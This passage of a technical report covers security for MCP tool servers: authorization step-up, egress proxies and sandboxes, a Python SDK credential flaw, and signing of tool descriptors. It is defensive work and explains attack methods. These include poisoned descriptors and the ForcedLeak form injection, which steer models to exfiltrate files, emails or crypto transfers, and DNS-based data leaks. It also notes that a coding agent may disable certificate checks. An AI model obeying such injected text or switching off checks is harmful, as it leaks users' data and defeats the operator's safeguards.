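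| What the server asks for | Named scopes | A maximum login age (`max_age`) or a type of login (`acr_values`) |
| What the client seeks | A token with more permissions | A fresh login |

MCP's authorization rules include only one item from the right-hand column, the 401 status code, which they use for missing or invalid tokens. A server that used a scope challenge to check for a person would make the problem worse, because the agent would return with more authority, possibly without a new login. WorkOS thinks MCP left the other terms out deliberately to keep its rules simple, and proposes adding them to the existing flow. Authorization servers would also have to support these terms at the addresses MCP clients use.

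For now, an operator can build a confirmation step with URL mode elicitation, which Model Context Protocol added in the November 2025 revision. This feature lets a tool server pause a call and ask the host to open a web page that the host cannot inspect. Following WorkOS's advice, docs.example might handle the change to the contract like this:

1. It receives the call and checks the token as usual. Before running the tool, it stores the user's identifier from the token and a hash of the call's arguments.
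2. It asks the host to send the user to an approval page. The host shows the full address and opens it if the user agrees.
3. docs.example requires a fresh login and confirms that the person matches the user identified in the token.
4. The page shows the contract and the proposed change.
5. If the user approves, docs.example records the login time and creates an approval that expires quickly and works once.
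6. The host repeats the call. docs.example hashes the arguments again and runs the tool only if they match.

Without the identity check in step 3, an attacker could start a request and trick someone else into completing it. The hash prevents an agent from getting approval for a harmless edit and then using that approval for a different one. But neither helps if the user doesn't read the page, so step 4 needs to show the old and new bank details clearly.

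This procedure requires someone to be there to approve the call. An overnight job would wait until morning, and if the agent asked about every saved invoice, the user would learn to approve without looking. It makes more sense to reserve the procedure for calls such as deleting a folder or changing payment details. The operator of docs.example knows its own tools, so it can choose these calls without relying on the hints in the descriptor. It is also somewhat unclear whether MCP allows the procedure, because its rules forbid servers from using URL mode elicitation as a substitute for authorization. WorkOS thinks asking an already authorized user to confirm an action is different, but acknowledges that the specification doesn't spell out the boundary.

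### Scopes that only accumulate

After the agent saves the corrected invoice, it keeps `files:write` for the rest of the grant, because a client combines old scopes with new ones at each step-up. Suppose the user then asks for a summary of forty invoices from outside suppliers. The agent only needs to read them, but it still has permission to write, and any of the invoices could contain hidden instructions.

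OAuth already offers a modest remedy by letting a client request fewer scopes when it uses its refresh token. The host could then get a read-only access token for the summary, but the refresh token would keep its full permissions.

Token Exchange is more useful when another program does part of the work. The host might give the summary to a second agent. The host's client would send the broad token to auth.example and request a new one for the second agent, with only `files:read`. auth.example can record both the user and the second agent in the new token, so docs.example's logs show who acted for whom. docs.example could use the same method to get its own token for storage.example, where it keeps the files.

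The second agent never receives the broad token. Hidden text might still make it read the wrong file, but docs.example would refuse any attempt to write. This protection fails if the host responds to the refusal by automatically starting step-up or repeating the call with the broad token. The host therefore has to divide the work in advance and treat some refusals as final, which makes the agent less flexible.

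The exchange's value to the firm also depends on auth.example. Token Exchange defines how to request another token, but the authorization server decides whether to issue it and with what permissions. Each exchange adds a network request and another credential to protect.

### When the server does not say which scope it needs

An agent can start with too much access even if the task never grows, because a client that gets no scope hint requests everything the server advertises. That could include `files:write` even when the user only wants the total on one invoice. The operator can easily fix this by naming the required scope in every challenge. The user can't change the server's challenges, but a well-designed consent page can let them approve part of the request. Under Cloudflare's guidance, the page must show the client's name, the scopes and the hostname that will receive the tokens. Cloudflare's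 sample page adds a checkbox for each scope and passes on only the ones the user leaves selected.

All the boxes in the sample start out ticked, so a user who clicks "Allow" without changing anything grants every scope. A user who wants to clear `files:write` has to understand what the label covers, and may see the request again at the next step-up. Starting with the boxes clear would be more cautious, but more calls would fail and users would visit the consent page more often.

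### The September 2026 flaw in the official Python kit

A client also relies on the tool server to identify which authorization server to use. In September 2026, the maintainers of MCP's official Python software development kit (SDK) fixed a flaw in how the SDK handled this information. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that affected versions could send credentials for a genuine service to an attacker.

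The security firm Cycode reported that the kit didn't always check whether the details a tool server supplied matched the authorization server it should have expected. A malicious tool server could name an authorization server that the attacker ran, or supply metadata that named the genuine one but directed the credentials elsewhere. The kit could then send the attacker the client's long-lived secret, the authorization code and the PKCE verifier, so PKCE gave no protection.

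Cycode carried out the full attack and obtained a valid access token with whatever permissions the application had. For the firm, that could mean an attacker holding a correctly scoped token for docs.example. DPoP alone would not have prevented this, because an attacker with the client's secret can request a new token and bind it to their own key.

| Release line | Affected versions | First fixed version |
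|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 | 1.30.0 |
| 2.x | 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 | 2.2.0 |

The maintainers rated the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 for two components that log in without a user, and 6.5 for the interactive component, because someone must start the sign-in there. That person would see the genuine login page, so even someone careful would have little reason for suspicion. As of 29 September, the flaw had no CVE number, the usual public identifier for a vulnerability.

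It affected applications that used the kit's OAuth components as a client over HTTP and could connect to a server they didn't fully control while holding credentials for a real login service. It did not affect tool servers built with the kit, local clients using standard input and output, or clients that attached their own tokens.

The general weakness was known well before the fix. Earlier in 2026, the blogger felixbillieres reported to Anthropic a related attack that used false metadata. Anthropic confirmed the analysis but closed the report as a duplicate of an issue already under public discussion. On 31 July, *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0*, a compatibility check by the software vendor Zuplo, still recorded no issuer validation. That version of the SDK followed the November 2025 revision of MCP, which, Dissanayaka notes, encouraged clients to check the issuer in authorization responses but did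 not require it.

The fixed versions work out which authorization server to expect before they fetch its metadata, and reject metadata that names another. For the two components that run without a user, the developer must install the update and also set the `issuer` option to the authorization server that the credentials belong to. The client then requests tokens only if the discovered issuer matches that value exactly, according to Model Context Protocol's *client_credentials*, the kit's reference page for these components. An older component, `RFC7523OAuthClientProvider`, has no such option, so its users need to move to one of the other two.

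The Hacker News also advises developers to clear stored client registrations once after upgrading, because the old records aren't tied to an issuer. If a client may have connected to an untrusted server, its operator should replace the client secret and revoke its tokens, since the update can't take back credentials an attacker already has.

Developers could easily miss the extra step, because version 1.30.0 warns about a missing `issuer` with a type of warning that Python hides by default. The maintainers plan to require `issuer` in version 3.0, but the latest release listed in Releasebot's *MCP Python SDK Updates & Release Notes* in early October was 2.3.0. Until `issuer` is required, a client that logs in without a user and has not set it will still send its credentials to whichever authorization server the tool server directs it to.

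## How does an egress policy limit where a tool can send data?

In the attack on MCP's Python kit, the client had to connect to the attacker's server before it could send credentials there. A tool that secretly sends out copies of invoices also has to make a connection. An egress policy can stop both leaks if it doesn't permit connections to the attacker's server. But it may not stop the credential leak, because the attacker could run the false login service at the same address as the malicious tool server, which the user has already agreed to contact.

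Scopes don't restrict where invoice-reader sends a PDF that is already on the firm's disk. The firm expects the package to contact only ocr.example, and has to enforce this from outside the package because a malicious package won't limit its own connections.

### Making the proxy the only way out

A proxy is a program that makes network connections for other programs, so an operator can apply rules in one place. The easiest way to use one is to set environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which most network libraries read before they connect. However, a program can ignore these variables. The blog post *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, by simedw, includes a few lines of Python that bypass the proxy by opening a network socket directly.

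Next, the operator removes the routes that bypass the proxy. Docker, which runs programs in isolated environments called containers, can create an internal network with no route to the internet. The operator puts invoice-reader on this network and connects the proxy to both the internal network and the internet. If invoice-reader tries to reach collect.example, an attacker's server, directly, the connection fails.

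Some smaller routes remain. The container can still contact anything else on the internal network, and possibly services on the machine that runs it. Firewall rules written for IPv4, the older internet address system, also don't apply to IPv6 traffic. The production setup that simedw describes therefore adds a firewall outside the container that permits only one destination, the proxy's address and port. The setup also blocks all other connections to the machine and turns IPv6 off. The proxy variables remain only to help ordinary software find the proxy.

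This assumes the tool can't change the firewall. A container with administrative rights over the network, or one that shares the machine's network, could undo the rules from inside.

### DNS, private addresses and redirects

A program whose direct connections are blocked can still send data out by looking up names in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. Suppose invoice-reader looks up `de89370400440532013000.collect.example`, where the first part is a supplier's bank account number. The query passes through ordinary DNS servers to the one for collect.example, which the attacker runs, so the attacker gets the account number even though invoice-reader never connected to collect.example. A DNS name can hold about 250 characters, so a whole document would take many lookups, but a password or an account number fits in one.

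Docker's internal network has this gap because Docker still gives each container a DNS service. To close it, simedw blocks DNS inside the container and lets the proxy look up every name. Some programs, including Claude Code, then need a setting that stops them from looking up names themselves.

The proxy also has to check the address that a DNS lookup returns. Whoever controls the DNS records for a permitted name can point it at a private address on the firm's internal network, or at 169.254.169.254, where a program on Amazon's cloud can request temporary credentials for its machine. A well-designed proxy refuses private and other special-purpose addresses even when the name is on the allowlist.

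The proxy must then connect to the exact address it checked. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the attacker's DNS server first returns a harmless public address and, moments later, a private one. A proxy that looks up the name once for the check and again for the connection would approve the public address but connect to the private one.

A permitted server can also answer with a redirect, which directs the client to repeat its request at another address. If invoice-reader follows a redirect from ocr.example to collect.example, it makes a new request, and the proxy checks that request like any other. But a proxy or web-fetching service that follows redirects itself and checks only the first address can send data to a server the policy doesn't permit.

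### What a proxy can read in an HTTPS request

To send an HTTPS request through a proxy, a program first asks the proxy to connect to a host name and port, such as `ocr.example:443`. The proxy can then refuse or allow the connection. If it allows the connection and only relays data, the program and `ocr.example` encrypt their traffic end to end, so the proxy can't read the request.

A proxy can read the request if it terminates TLS, which means decrypting the traffic and encrypting it again:

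1. The operator creates a private certificate authority and sets up the container to trust it.
2. When invoice-reader connects, the proxy presents a certificate for ocr.example signed by this authority.
3. invoice-reader encrypts its request to the proxy, which decrypts and checks it.
4. If the rules allow the request, the proxy sends it to the real ocr.example over a second TLS connection.

| Part of the request | Proxy that passes data along | Proxy that terminates TLS |
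|---|---|---|
| Host name and port | Readable | Readable |
| Amount and timing of data | Readable | Readable |
| Method and path | Hidden | Readable |
| Headers, including credentials | Hidden | Readable |
| Body, such as the PDF | Hidden | Readable |

Because the proxy can read requests, it can also handle credentials. The container holds only a placeholder key, which the proxy replaces with the real one as the request leaves. This helps protect invoice-reader's key for ocr.example, which might give full control of the firm's account. The package could no longer copy the key, but it could still use the account through the proxy. The firm would therefore also need rules on what the package may request.

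To terminate TLS, the proxy needs programs to trust its certificate. Software written in different languages looks for trusted certificates in different places, so simedw sets five variables to cover them. If one is missing, some program will report a TLS error, and a coding agent may respond by turning off certificate checks. Some programs accept only a particular certificate or key for a service, so they reject the proxy's. The proxy also handles readable copies of everything the tools send, so anyone who breaks into it can read the firm's invoices.

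### A default-deny policy for invoice-reader

Under a default-deny policy, the proxy refuses every connection unless a rule allows it. The policy below follows the format of a sample NVIDIA (2026) published for OpenShell, its sandbox software for agents. A sandbox restricts what the programs inside it can do.

```yaml
version: 1
network_policies:
  invoice_ocr:
    name: invoice-ocr
    endpoints:
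      - host: ocr.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        tls: terminate
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: POST
              path: /v1/read
    binaries:
      - { path: /usr/local/bin/invoice-reader }
```

Suppose the user asks for the total on the March invoice. If the proxy also makes the address check described above, the upload goes like this:

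1. invoice-reader asks the proxy to connect to ocr.example on port 443.
2. The proxy identifies the program that is asking and looks for a policy block that lists both the program and the destination. It finds `invoice_ocr`.
3. It looks up ocr.example, confirms that the address is public and connects to that address.
4. It decrypts the request, finds a POST to `/v1/read` and matches it to the rule.
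5. It forwards the PDF to ocr.example and returns the text to invoice-reader.

Suppose a new version of invoice-reader also uploads each PDF to collect.example. The proxy recognises the program but finds no block that lists this destination, so it refuses to connect and the PDF never reaches collect.example. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026) explains that OpenShell logs the destination, port, program and reason for each refusal. Someone at the firm has to read that log, because the user may notice nothing while the upload to ocr.example still works and the agent still reports the right total.

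Each rule in the policy narrows what the package can do:

| Rule | Example of a request it refuses | What could still get through without the next rule |
|---|---|---|
| Host `ocr.example` | An upload to collect.example | Connections to other ports on ocr.example |
| Port `443` | A connection to a database port on ocr.example | Uploads by other programs in the sandbox |
| Program `invoice-reader` | An upload by a different program | Requests to delete stored files |
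| Method `POST` | A DELETE request | POST requests to other parts of the service |
| Path `/v1/read` | A POST to `/v1/share` | Any content sent to `/v1/read` |

The program rule is weaker for tools written as scripts, because the running program is then the script's interpreter. For example, NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* lets Claude Code reach its services by listing both the `claude` program and `node`, which runs JavaScript. As written, that rule also lets any other JavaScript program that `node` runs in the same sandbox reach those services.

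Method rules don't stop all data from leaving. NVIDIA suggests permitting GET requests and blocking POST and PUT requests that could send data out, but a program can also send data in a GET request's web address. The method also doesn't always distinguish downloads from uploads. Git, the version-control program, uses POST for both, so OpenShell's default policy permits POST only on the path that Git uses for downloads.

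### Which process the policy covers

A policy on the agent's process may not cover its tools. The firm might set its host to fetch pages only from docs.example, but invoice-reader is a separate process that makes its own connections. If the host applies the rule in its own code, or runs only the agent's commands in a sandbox, invoice-reader can still upload invoices to any server.

The firm could put the host and all its local tool servers in one sandbox. That covers every process, but if they share one allowlist, invoice-reader can contact every destination the other programs need, such as the model provider's service. Separate rules for each tool server avoid this.

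Egress policies also help when a leak passes through two tools. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a poisoned tool descriptor that contains instructions for the model to read files through one server and send their contents to malicious.org through a second server that fetches web pages. The attack works even if the first server can't contact malicious.org, but it fails if the second server's policy permits only the documentation site that the task requires.

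For a remote server, the firm's policy can control only whether the host may connect to docs.example. The operator of docs.example can then forward the data without using the firm's network. The firm can send less data, choose an operator whose practices it trusts or use a local tool instead.

### Connections that a descriptor could cause

A tool descriptor may also cause the host to make connections. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) lets input schemas use any keyword from JSON Schema 2020-12, the format that describes a tool's arguments. The previous definition listed only `type`, `properties` and `required`, according to the protocol's proposal for the change. The full set includes `$ref`, which points to a definition in the same document or at a web address.

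A supplier could publish a schema with a reference to `https://collect.example/schema.json`. If the host fetched that URL while loading the descriptor, the supplier would learn the host's network address and when it loaded the tool. The reference could also point to a private page on the firm's network. An egress policy on the tool server wouldn't block either request, because the host would make both.

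The revision added rules for resolving such references. According to a summary by the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, software must not fetch external references automatically and should limit how deeply schemas can nest and how long validation can take. A host that follows the first rule won't contact collect.example just because a descriptor mentions it. If the host's developer overlooked that rule, an egress policy on the host could still block the request.

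### How current designs differ

Docker's *Network policies* describes an experimental feature for agents that run in small virtual machines. A proxy filters HTTP and HTTPS traffic, and the sandbox blocks connections that use other protocols. By default, the proxy allows all public destinations and blocks only private and other local addresses, so invoice-reader could still upload a PDF to collect.example.

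The firm would have to switch to a policy that blocks every destination by default and allow ocr.example as an exception. The documentation confusingly calls this "denylist mode" and uses "allowlist mode" for a policy that allows everything by default. This report follows the usual terminology, in which an allowlist blocks everything that isn't on it.

To save time, Docker's proxy also skips the address check for any host the user has explicitly allowed. If the user had allowed ocr.example and someone changed its DNS record to a private address, Docker's proxy would apparently let the connection through, whereas the proxy simedw describes would refuse it.

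OpenShell blocks connections by default. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* states that the proxy allows a connection only if the destination and the calling program match the same block of the policy. According to NVIDIA's description of the policy format, an operator can change the network rules while the sandbox is running, but has to recreate the sandbox to change which directories the agent may read. The firm, or anyone else with permission to update the policy, could therefore add a destination without interrupting a long task.

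AgentBound instead gives each tool server a manifest, a file that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. Bühler and colleagues modelled it on the permissions that Android apps declare. When the host starts a server, the user approves specific directories and destinations within those categories. AgentBound then runs the server in its own container:

1. It installs the server's package while the network is still open.
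2. It looks up each permitted host name and adds the resulting addresses to the container's firewall.
3. It blocks all other traffic and leaves the server to run.

This needs no changes to the tool server, but it has drawbacks. Many websites can share one address, so permitting the address of ocr.example might also permit unrelated sites. If ocr.example moves to a new address during a long session, AgentBound's firewall will block connections to it. A package that runs code during installation could also use the network before the restrictions apply.

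Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound on servers with known attacks. One was a mapping tool whose stated destination is `maps.googleapis.com`, but which assembles a different address from character codes as it runs. AgentBound blocked the connection because that address wasn't on the list of allowed addresses. Across two public sets of malicious and vulnerable servers, it prevented nine attacks. It did not prevent an attack in which a poisoned time tool contains instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to the attacker, because that attack changes only the details of a permitted request. In timing tests, AgentBound added less than half a second to start-up and under a millisecond to common operations.

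The manifests are harder to judge. The team used language models to generate them for 296 popular servers and reports that the servers' developers found 80.9% of those they checked to be correct. The team asked developers about 96 servers, but most didn't reply, and the percentage appears to rest on 21 manifests, of which developers accepted 17 and rejected four. The developers also reviewed only broad permissions, so the check did not test whether a model can accurately list the permitted hosts. The specific hosts matter because about 83% of all the generated manifests requested outgoing network access, so knowing that a server needs the network does little to distinguish it from others.

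Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, released in May 2026, applies rules in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It does this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. A tool can ignore a proxy setting, but it still needs the kernel to open a network connection, and the kernel can block it. The rules can cover files, programs and destinations, and an operator can reapply them for each tool call.

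*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi et al., 2026) tested seven configurations of MCPGuard-Dynamic with a tool that opens its own socket and sends data to an unlisted host. The data got out in every trial under the three configurations without eBPF, and in none under the four that used it. Each configuration had only three trials, but the consistent results support enforcing rules below the application level. The eBPF rules didn't stop tools from hiding data in requests to permitted hosts, which a later section covers.

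| Design | What it confines | Treatment of unlisted public hosts | What its network rules can specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker sandboxes | One sandbox | Allows by default | Host, port, address range |
| OpenShell | One sandbox, with rules for each program | Refuses | Host, port, program, method, path |
| AgentBound | One tool server | Refuses | Host, converted to addresses at start-up |
| MCPGuard-Dynamic | One tool server's process | Refuses with eBPF on | Destination host |

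OpenShell's rules are the most precise for invoice-reader because they can distinguish reading a document from sharing it on the same service. AgentBound is simpler if the firm only wants to limit which services each tool server contacts.

### Comparing what tools declare with what they do

To write an allowlist, the firm must know which destinations a tool needs, but the supplier's descriptor may not mention them. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a scanner, now called SandScope, that compares a tool server's descriptors with its behaviour.

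The scanner starts a server, requests its list of tools and calls some that appear safe. It fills in the arguments from each tool's schema and records signs of network activity, such as blocked connections or output that mentions fetching a web page. Separately, it uses the tools' names, descriptions and schemas to judge whether the server declares that it can communicate with outside services.

The team collected 100 popular MCP repositories. Only 35 completed a first scan, mostly because the others failed to build or start. In a second scan with more tool calls, 33 of the 35 ran successfully:

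| Result | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Declared network use, and the scan observed it | 5 |
| Declared network use, but the scan did not observe it | 14 |
| Did not declare network use, but the scan observed it | 4 |
| Neither declared nor observed | 10 |

Of the nine repositories with observed network activity, four had not declared it. One of the four had a desktop configuration tool with no apparent need for the network, but the scanner recorded blocked connections to an outside server that supports web browsers. Such a case could result from an incomplete description or from an error in how the scanner classified the tools. The sample is too small to estimate how common undeclared connections are.

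Suppliers in the 14 declared-only cases may have described their tools accurately, because many tools contact a service only when they have a valid account or particular arguments, which an automatic scan may lack. A scan can also miss hidden connections. In a controlled test of 30 programs, the scanner missed two that were designed to contact an attacker's server, because their output gave no sign of the connection.

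A scan is therefore more useful as a starting point for the allowlist than as the final list. The firm could add the destinations it expects, run invoice-reader on a few harmless documents and check what the proxy blocks. Docker keeps a log for this purpose that lists allowed and blocked hosts and the number of requests to each. The firm should still find out why the package needs a blocked host before allowing it, because the log would list collect.example in the same way as a legitimate service.

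### Where filtering by host fails

A rule that allows a whole host can be too broad to be useful. Many people publish content on github.com, so a tool that may contact it could upload an invoice to an attacker's repository there. Docker warns about this risk, although its own sample policy for restricting a sandbox to package managers includes github.com. A rule based on the URL path can help if the proxy terminates TLS. For example, OpenShell's default policy lets Git download from github.com but not upload to it. A rule that permits only one repository would be narrower.

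Domain fronting exploits services that host many websites behind the same servers. A tool asks the proxy to connect it to a permitted site, but its encrypted request inside that connection names a different site on the same service. If the service routes requests by the inner name, the data reaches the second site. A proxy that only passes data along can't read the inner name. One that terminates TLS can compare the two names and refuse the request if they differ, but the operator has to make sure it does. Docker cautions that fronting may get past its filters even though its proxy terminates TLS by default.

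Allowlists also go out of date. ForcedLeak, which the security firm Noma found in 2025, exploited an old entry in an allowlist used by Salesforce, a company that sells customer-management software. The target was Agentforce, its platform for AI agents. The example that Willison (2025) reproduces works like this:

1. The attacker fills in a public form for sales enquiries and includes instructions for the agent.
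2. A Salesforce user later asks the agent about the enquiry.
3. The agent follows the instructions. It collects customers' email addresses and puts them in the web address of an image at cdn.my-salesforce-cms.com.
4. The user's browser tries to load the image, which sends the email addresses to whoever controls that domain.

Salesforce's Content Security Policy, a list that tells the browser which sites a page may load content from, should have blocked images from unknown sites. But it still allowed every address under my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain whose registration had expired. Noma said in a statement quoted by Salesforce Ben that anyone could buy the domain and receive data through an address that Salesforce trusted.

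An egress policy around a tool server wouldn't have prevented this leak, because the user's browser made the connection. A rule that permitted only GET requests wouldn't have helped either, since browsers use GET to load images.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce introduced new controls on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and began checking links in its agents' output against a list of trusted addresses. The new list needs the same upkeep as the old one, because if the registration of a listed domain lapses, its next owner can receive whatever the list allows agents to send there.

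## How does a signature show where a tool descriptor came from?

Unlike an allowlist, which relies on domain names, a digital signature ties a document to a cryptographic key. If the supplier of invoice-reader signs its descriptor, someone who later buys the supplier's domain can't sign a new descriptor without the supplier's key. Most of the difficulty is in giving the host a way to know which key belongs to the supplier.

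### Hashes, key pairs and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, which PKCE also uses, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. Software can therefore compare hashes instead of whole documents. But a hash doesn't show who wrote a document, because anyone can compute it.

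The supplier generates a key pair, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. It then uses the private key to compute a signature from a document. Anyone with the public key can check that someone holding the private key signed exactly that document. Signing doesn't encrypt the document, so anyone can still read it.

### Signing a small descriptor

A JSON document can have the same meaning in many different byte sequences. Here are two versions of a shortened descriptor for invoice-reader:

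```json
{"name": "read_invoice", "inputSchema": {"type": "object"},
 "description": "Extract the total from a PDF invoice"}
```

```json
{"description": "Extract the total from a PDF invoice",
 "name": "read_invoice", "inputSchema": {"type": "object"}}
```

A JSON parser treats two descriptors that differ only in the order of their keys as the same object, but they have different hashes. Suppose the supplier signs a descriptor, and a gateway between the supplier and the host parses the message and writes it out again with the keys in a different order. Verification fails even though the meaning hasn't changed. Model Context Protocol recommends that servers return their tools in a consistent order, but this doesn't solve the problem because the recommendation doesn't cover the order of the keys inside each tool.

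The supplier and the host therefore need a canonical form, one agreed byte sequence for each document. Assay's *SPEC Tool Signing v1*, the signing format of a partly open-source security tool for MCP, uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. This scheme sorts the keys of every object, removes the spaces between elements and fixes one way to write each number and string. Both versions above become:

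```json
{"description":"Extract the total from a PDF invoice","inputSchema":{"type":"object"},"name":"read_invoice"}
```

The scheme keeps the order of lists, since that order may matter. It also leaves Unicode text as it is, so an "é" stored as one character and an "é" stored as a letter plus an accent give different hashes even though they look identical.

In Assay's format, the supplier's software signs the descriptor like this:

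1. It removes any existing signature and puts the rest in canonical form, which here takes 108 bytes.
2. It computes the SHA-256 hash of those bytes.
3. It adds a prefix with a type label and two lengths, so the text to sign begins `DSSEv1 35 application/vnd.assay.tool+json;v=1 108`, followed by the canonical descriptor.
4. It signs this text with the private key, using an algorithm called Ed25519.
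5. It attaches the hash, the signature and an identifier for the key to the descriptor, in a field named `x-assay-sig`.

The 35 is the length of the type label. The label prevents an attacker from presenting a signature on a tool definition as a signature on another kind of document.

To verify the descriptor, the host removes `x-assay-sig`, produces the canonical form itself and compares the hash. It then looks for the key among those it trusts, adds the same prefix and checks the signature. In symbols, the host accepts descriptor $d$ with signature $\sigma$ only if

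$$pk \in T \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Verify}(pk,\ E(C(d)),\ \sigma) = \text{true}$$

where $pk$ is the public key, $C$ produces the canonical form and $E$ adds the prefix. $T$ is the trust root, the set of keys or identities that the host accepts as signers.

Suppose an attacker changes "Extract" to "Email" in the description. The hash no longer matches, but the attacker can compute and attach a new one without knowing any secret. The old signature isn't valid for the new text, however, and the attacker can't make a new one without the private key.

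The condition on $T$ matters just as much because Assay's signature field, `x-assay-sig`, includes a copy of the public key. An attacker can sign a false descriptor with their own key and attach the matching public key, and a host that used the attached copy without consulting its trust root would accept it. The field also gives a signing time, but the signed text excludes the whole field, so anyone who passes the descriptor on could apparently change the time unnoticed.

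When a descriptor links to an external file, such as an icon or a schema, the signature covers the file's web address but not its contents. The supplier can therefore replace the file without invalidating the signature.

### Package, manifest, descriptor and server statement

A supplier may sign the package that the firm installs, the manifest that lists the package's contents, or the descriptor that the model reads. The supplier or someone else may also sign a statement about the server. A host that displays "signed" without specifying what was signed could easily mislead its user.

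| Signed object | What a valid signature proves | What can change while it stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| Package | A holder of the key signed these exact files | Anything the code downloads as it runs |
| Manifest | A holder of the key signed this list of files, versions and permissions | Any file that the list names without a hash |
| Descriptor | A holder of the key signed this name, description and schema | The code behind the tool |
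| Statement about a server | The signer made this claim | Anything the claim doesn't cover |

Aun and colleagues define a "release" as one exact version of a package, including its manifest, code and dependencies, and have the publisher sign all of it together. They stress that the signature does not show what the code does with data. If the supplier hides an upload routine in invoice-reader, or unknowingly includes a compromised dependency, the signature covers the harmful code too.

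How much a signature on a manifest protects depends on what the manifest includes. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026), which proposes rules for releases of several linked files, requires the manifest to name its canonical form and hash algorithm. It also requires the signature to cover every field that determines authority, policy or versions. Otherwise an attacker could add a permission in an unsigned field without changing the signed part. If any listed file changes, the publisher must rebuild and reverify the manifest rather than patch the old one.

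A signed descriptor confirms what the supplier wrote about the tool, but not how the tool behaves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, repeatedly tested 59 tools from published MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven gave different responses from those recorded at the start, although their version numbers hadn't changed. The changes need not have been malicious, but a signature on an unchanged descriptor would have stayed valid throughout.

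The firm never receives the code for docs.example, so it can check only the descriptor and statements about the server. Metere proposes signed clearances for servers, which a later section covers. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a gateway that checks each descriptor and signs a credential linking the descriptor's hash to the identity of the software behind the tool, the route to that software and an expiry date. The host keeps the credentials and removes them from the descriptors before the model reads the descriptors. When the model calls a tool, the gateway rejects a credential that has expired or doesn't match.

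### How a host comes to trust a key

The simplest method is pinning, in which the host records the supplier's public key when the user approves invoice-reader and accepts later releases only if the same key signed them. This protects updates but not the first installation. If the firm first installs a fake package, the host pins the attacker's key and then rejects the real supplier's releases.

An operator's trust root also covers the first installation. The firm's administrator gets the supplier's key through a separate route, such as a contract or a verified support contact, and adds it to a list that the host can't extend by itself. Someone has to maintain the list and replace keys when suppliers do, which is manageable for ten suppliers but probably not for a thousand.

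Sigstore, a public signing service for software, replaces the supplier's long-lived key with an identity such as an email address or an automated build job:

1. The supplier's software generates a new key pair for this one signature.
2. The supplier logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, issues a certificate that links the new public key to the supplier's identity for about ten minutes.
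4. The software signs the package and discards the private key.
5. Rekor, a public log, records the signature and the certificate.

The host checks the signature, the certificate, the proof that the log contains the entry, and a trusted timestamp showing that the descriptor was signed while the certificate was valid. It must also compare the identity in the certificate with the expected one, because an attacker can get a valid Sigstore certificate for their own email address.

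Rekor is a transparency log, a list whose operator can add entries but can't remove any without detection. It relies on a Merkle tree, in which software hashes the entries, then pairs of those hashes, and so on until a single hash, called the root, remains. Changing an old entry would change the root. To prove that an entry is in a log of $N$ entries, the operator supplies about $\log_2 N$ hashes, or roughly 20 for a million entries.

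Someone who takes over the supplier's account can still sign a malicious release, but the log keeps a public record of the signing that the supplier can find if it checks. For MCP descriptors, this method was still mostly a plan in early 2026. Assay's *ADR-011* (2026), a design record, lists signing with local keys as delivered and Sigstore verification as pending for the commercial edition.

### Old releases and build records

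Suppose invoice-reader 1.2 has a serious flaw and the supplier fixes it in 1.3. The signature on 1.2 is still genuine, so an attacker who controls the download site can offer 1.2 as the latest release, and a host that only checks the signature against the pinned key will install it.

The Update Framework (TUF) addresses this with signed metadata about which files are current. It divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys:

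| Role | What its signed file contains |
|---|---|
| Root | The keys for every role, and how many signatures each needs |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the available packages |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current targets files |
| Timestamp | The hash and version of the current snapshot, with a short expiry |

The host starts with a root file that came with its own software. Before an update, it fetches the timestamp file, then the snapshot and targets files, and rejects any that has expired or has a lower version number than the previous copy. It then compares the package's hash with the one listed in the targets file. If an attacker replays an old targets file, the file fails the version check. A host that has never fetched the metadata has no earlier version number to compare, so on the first installation it relies on expiry dates and a correct clock to detect old files.

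None of this shows how the supplier made the package. If malware on a developer's laptop alters the code just before signing, the supplier signs the altered version. A build record can reveal the change. With in-toto, a framework for such records, the project's owner signs a plan that lists each step and who may carry it out. Whoever carries out a step signs the hashes of the files that went in and came out. The verifier then checks that the files leaving one step match those entering the next.

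SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard a build record is to forge. At its second build level, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At the third, the service also separates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own commands. The firm could then confirm that a particular service built invoice-reader from a particular version of the source code. The record would be accurate even if that source code contained the upload routine.

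### Expiry, revocation and stolen keys

If an attacker copies the supplier's private key on 1 May and the supplier doesn't notice until 20 May, every host accepts what the attacker signs in the meantime. The supplier can then revoke the key, but if hosts reject everything ever signed with it, they also reject the supplier's genuine release from April.

To keep the April release, a host needs reliable evidence of when the supplier signed it. A date chosen by the signer is no use, because the thief can write "30 April". An entry in a transparency log or a timestamp from an independent service is much better evidence. *Beyond Object Validation* sets a related requirement that revocation distinguish a release that was once valid from one that never met the rules.

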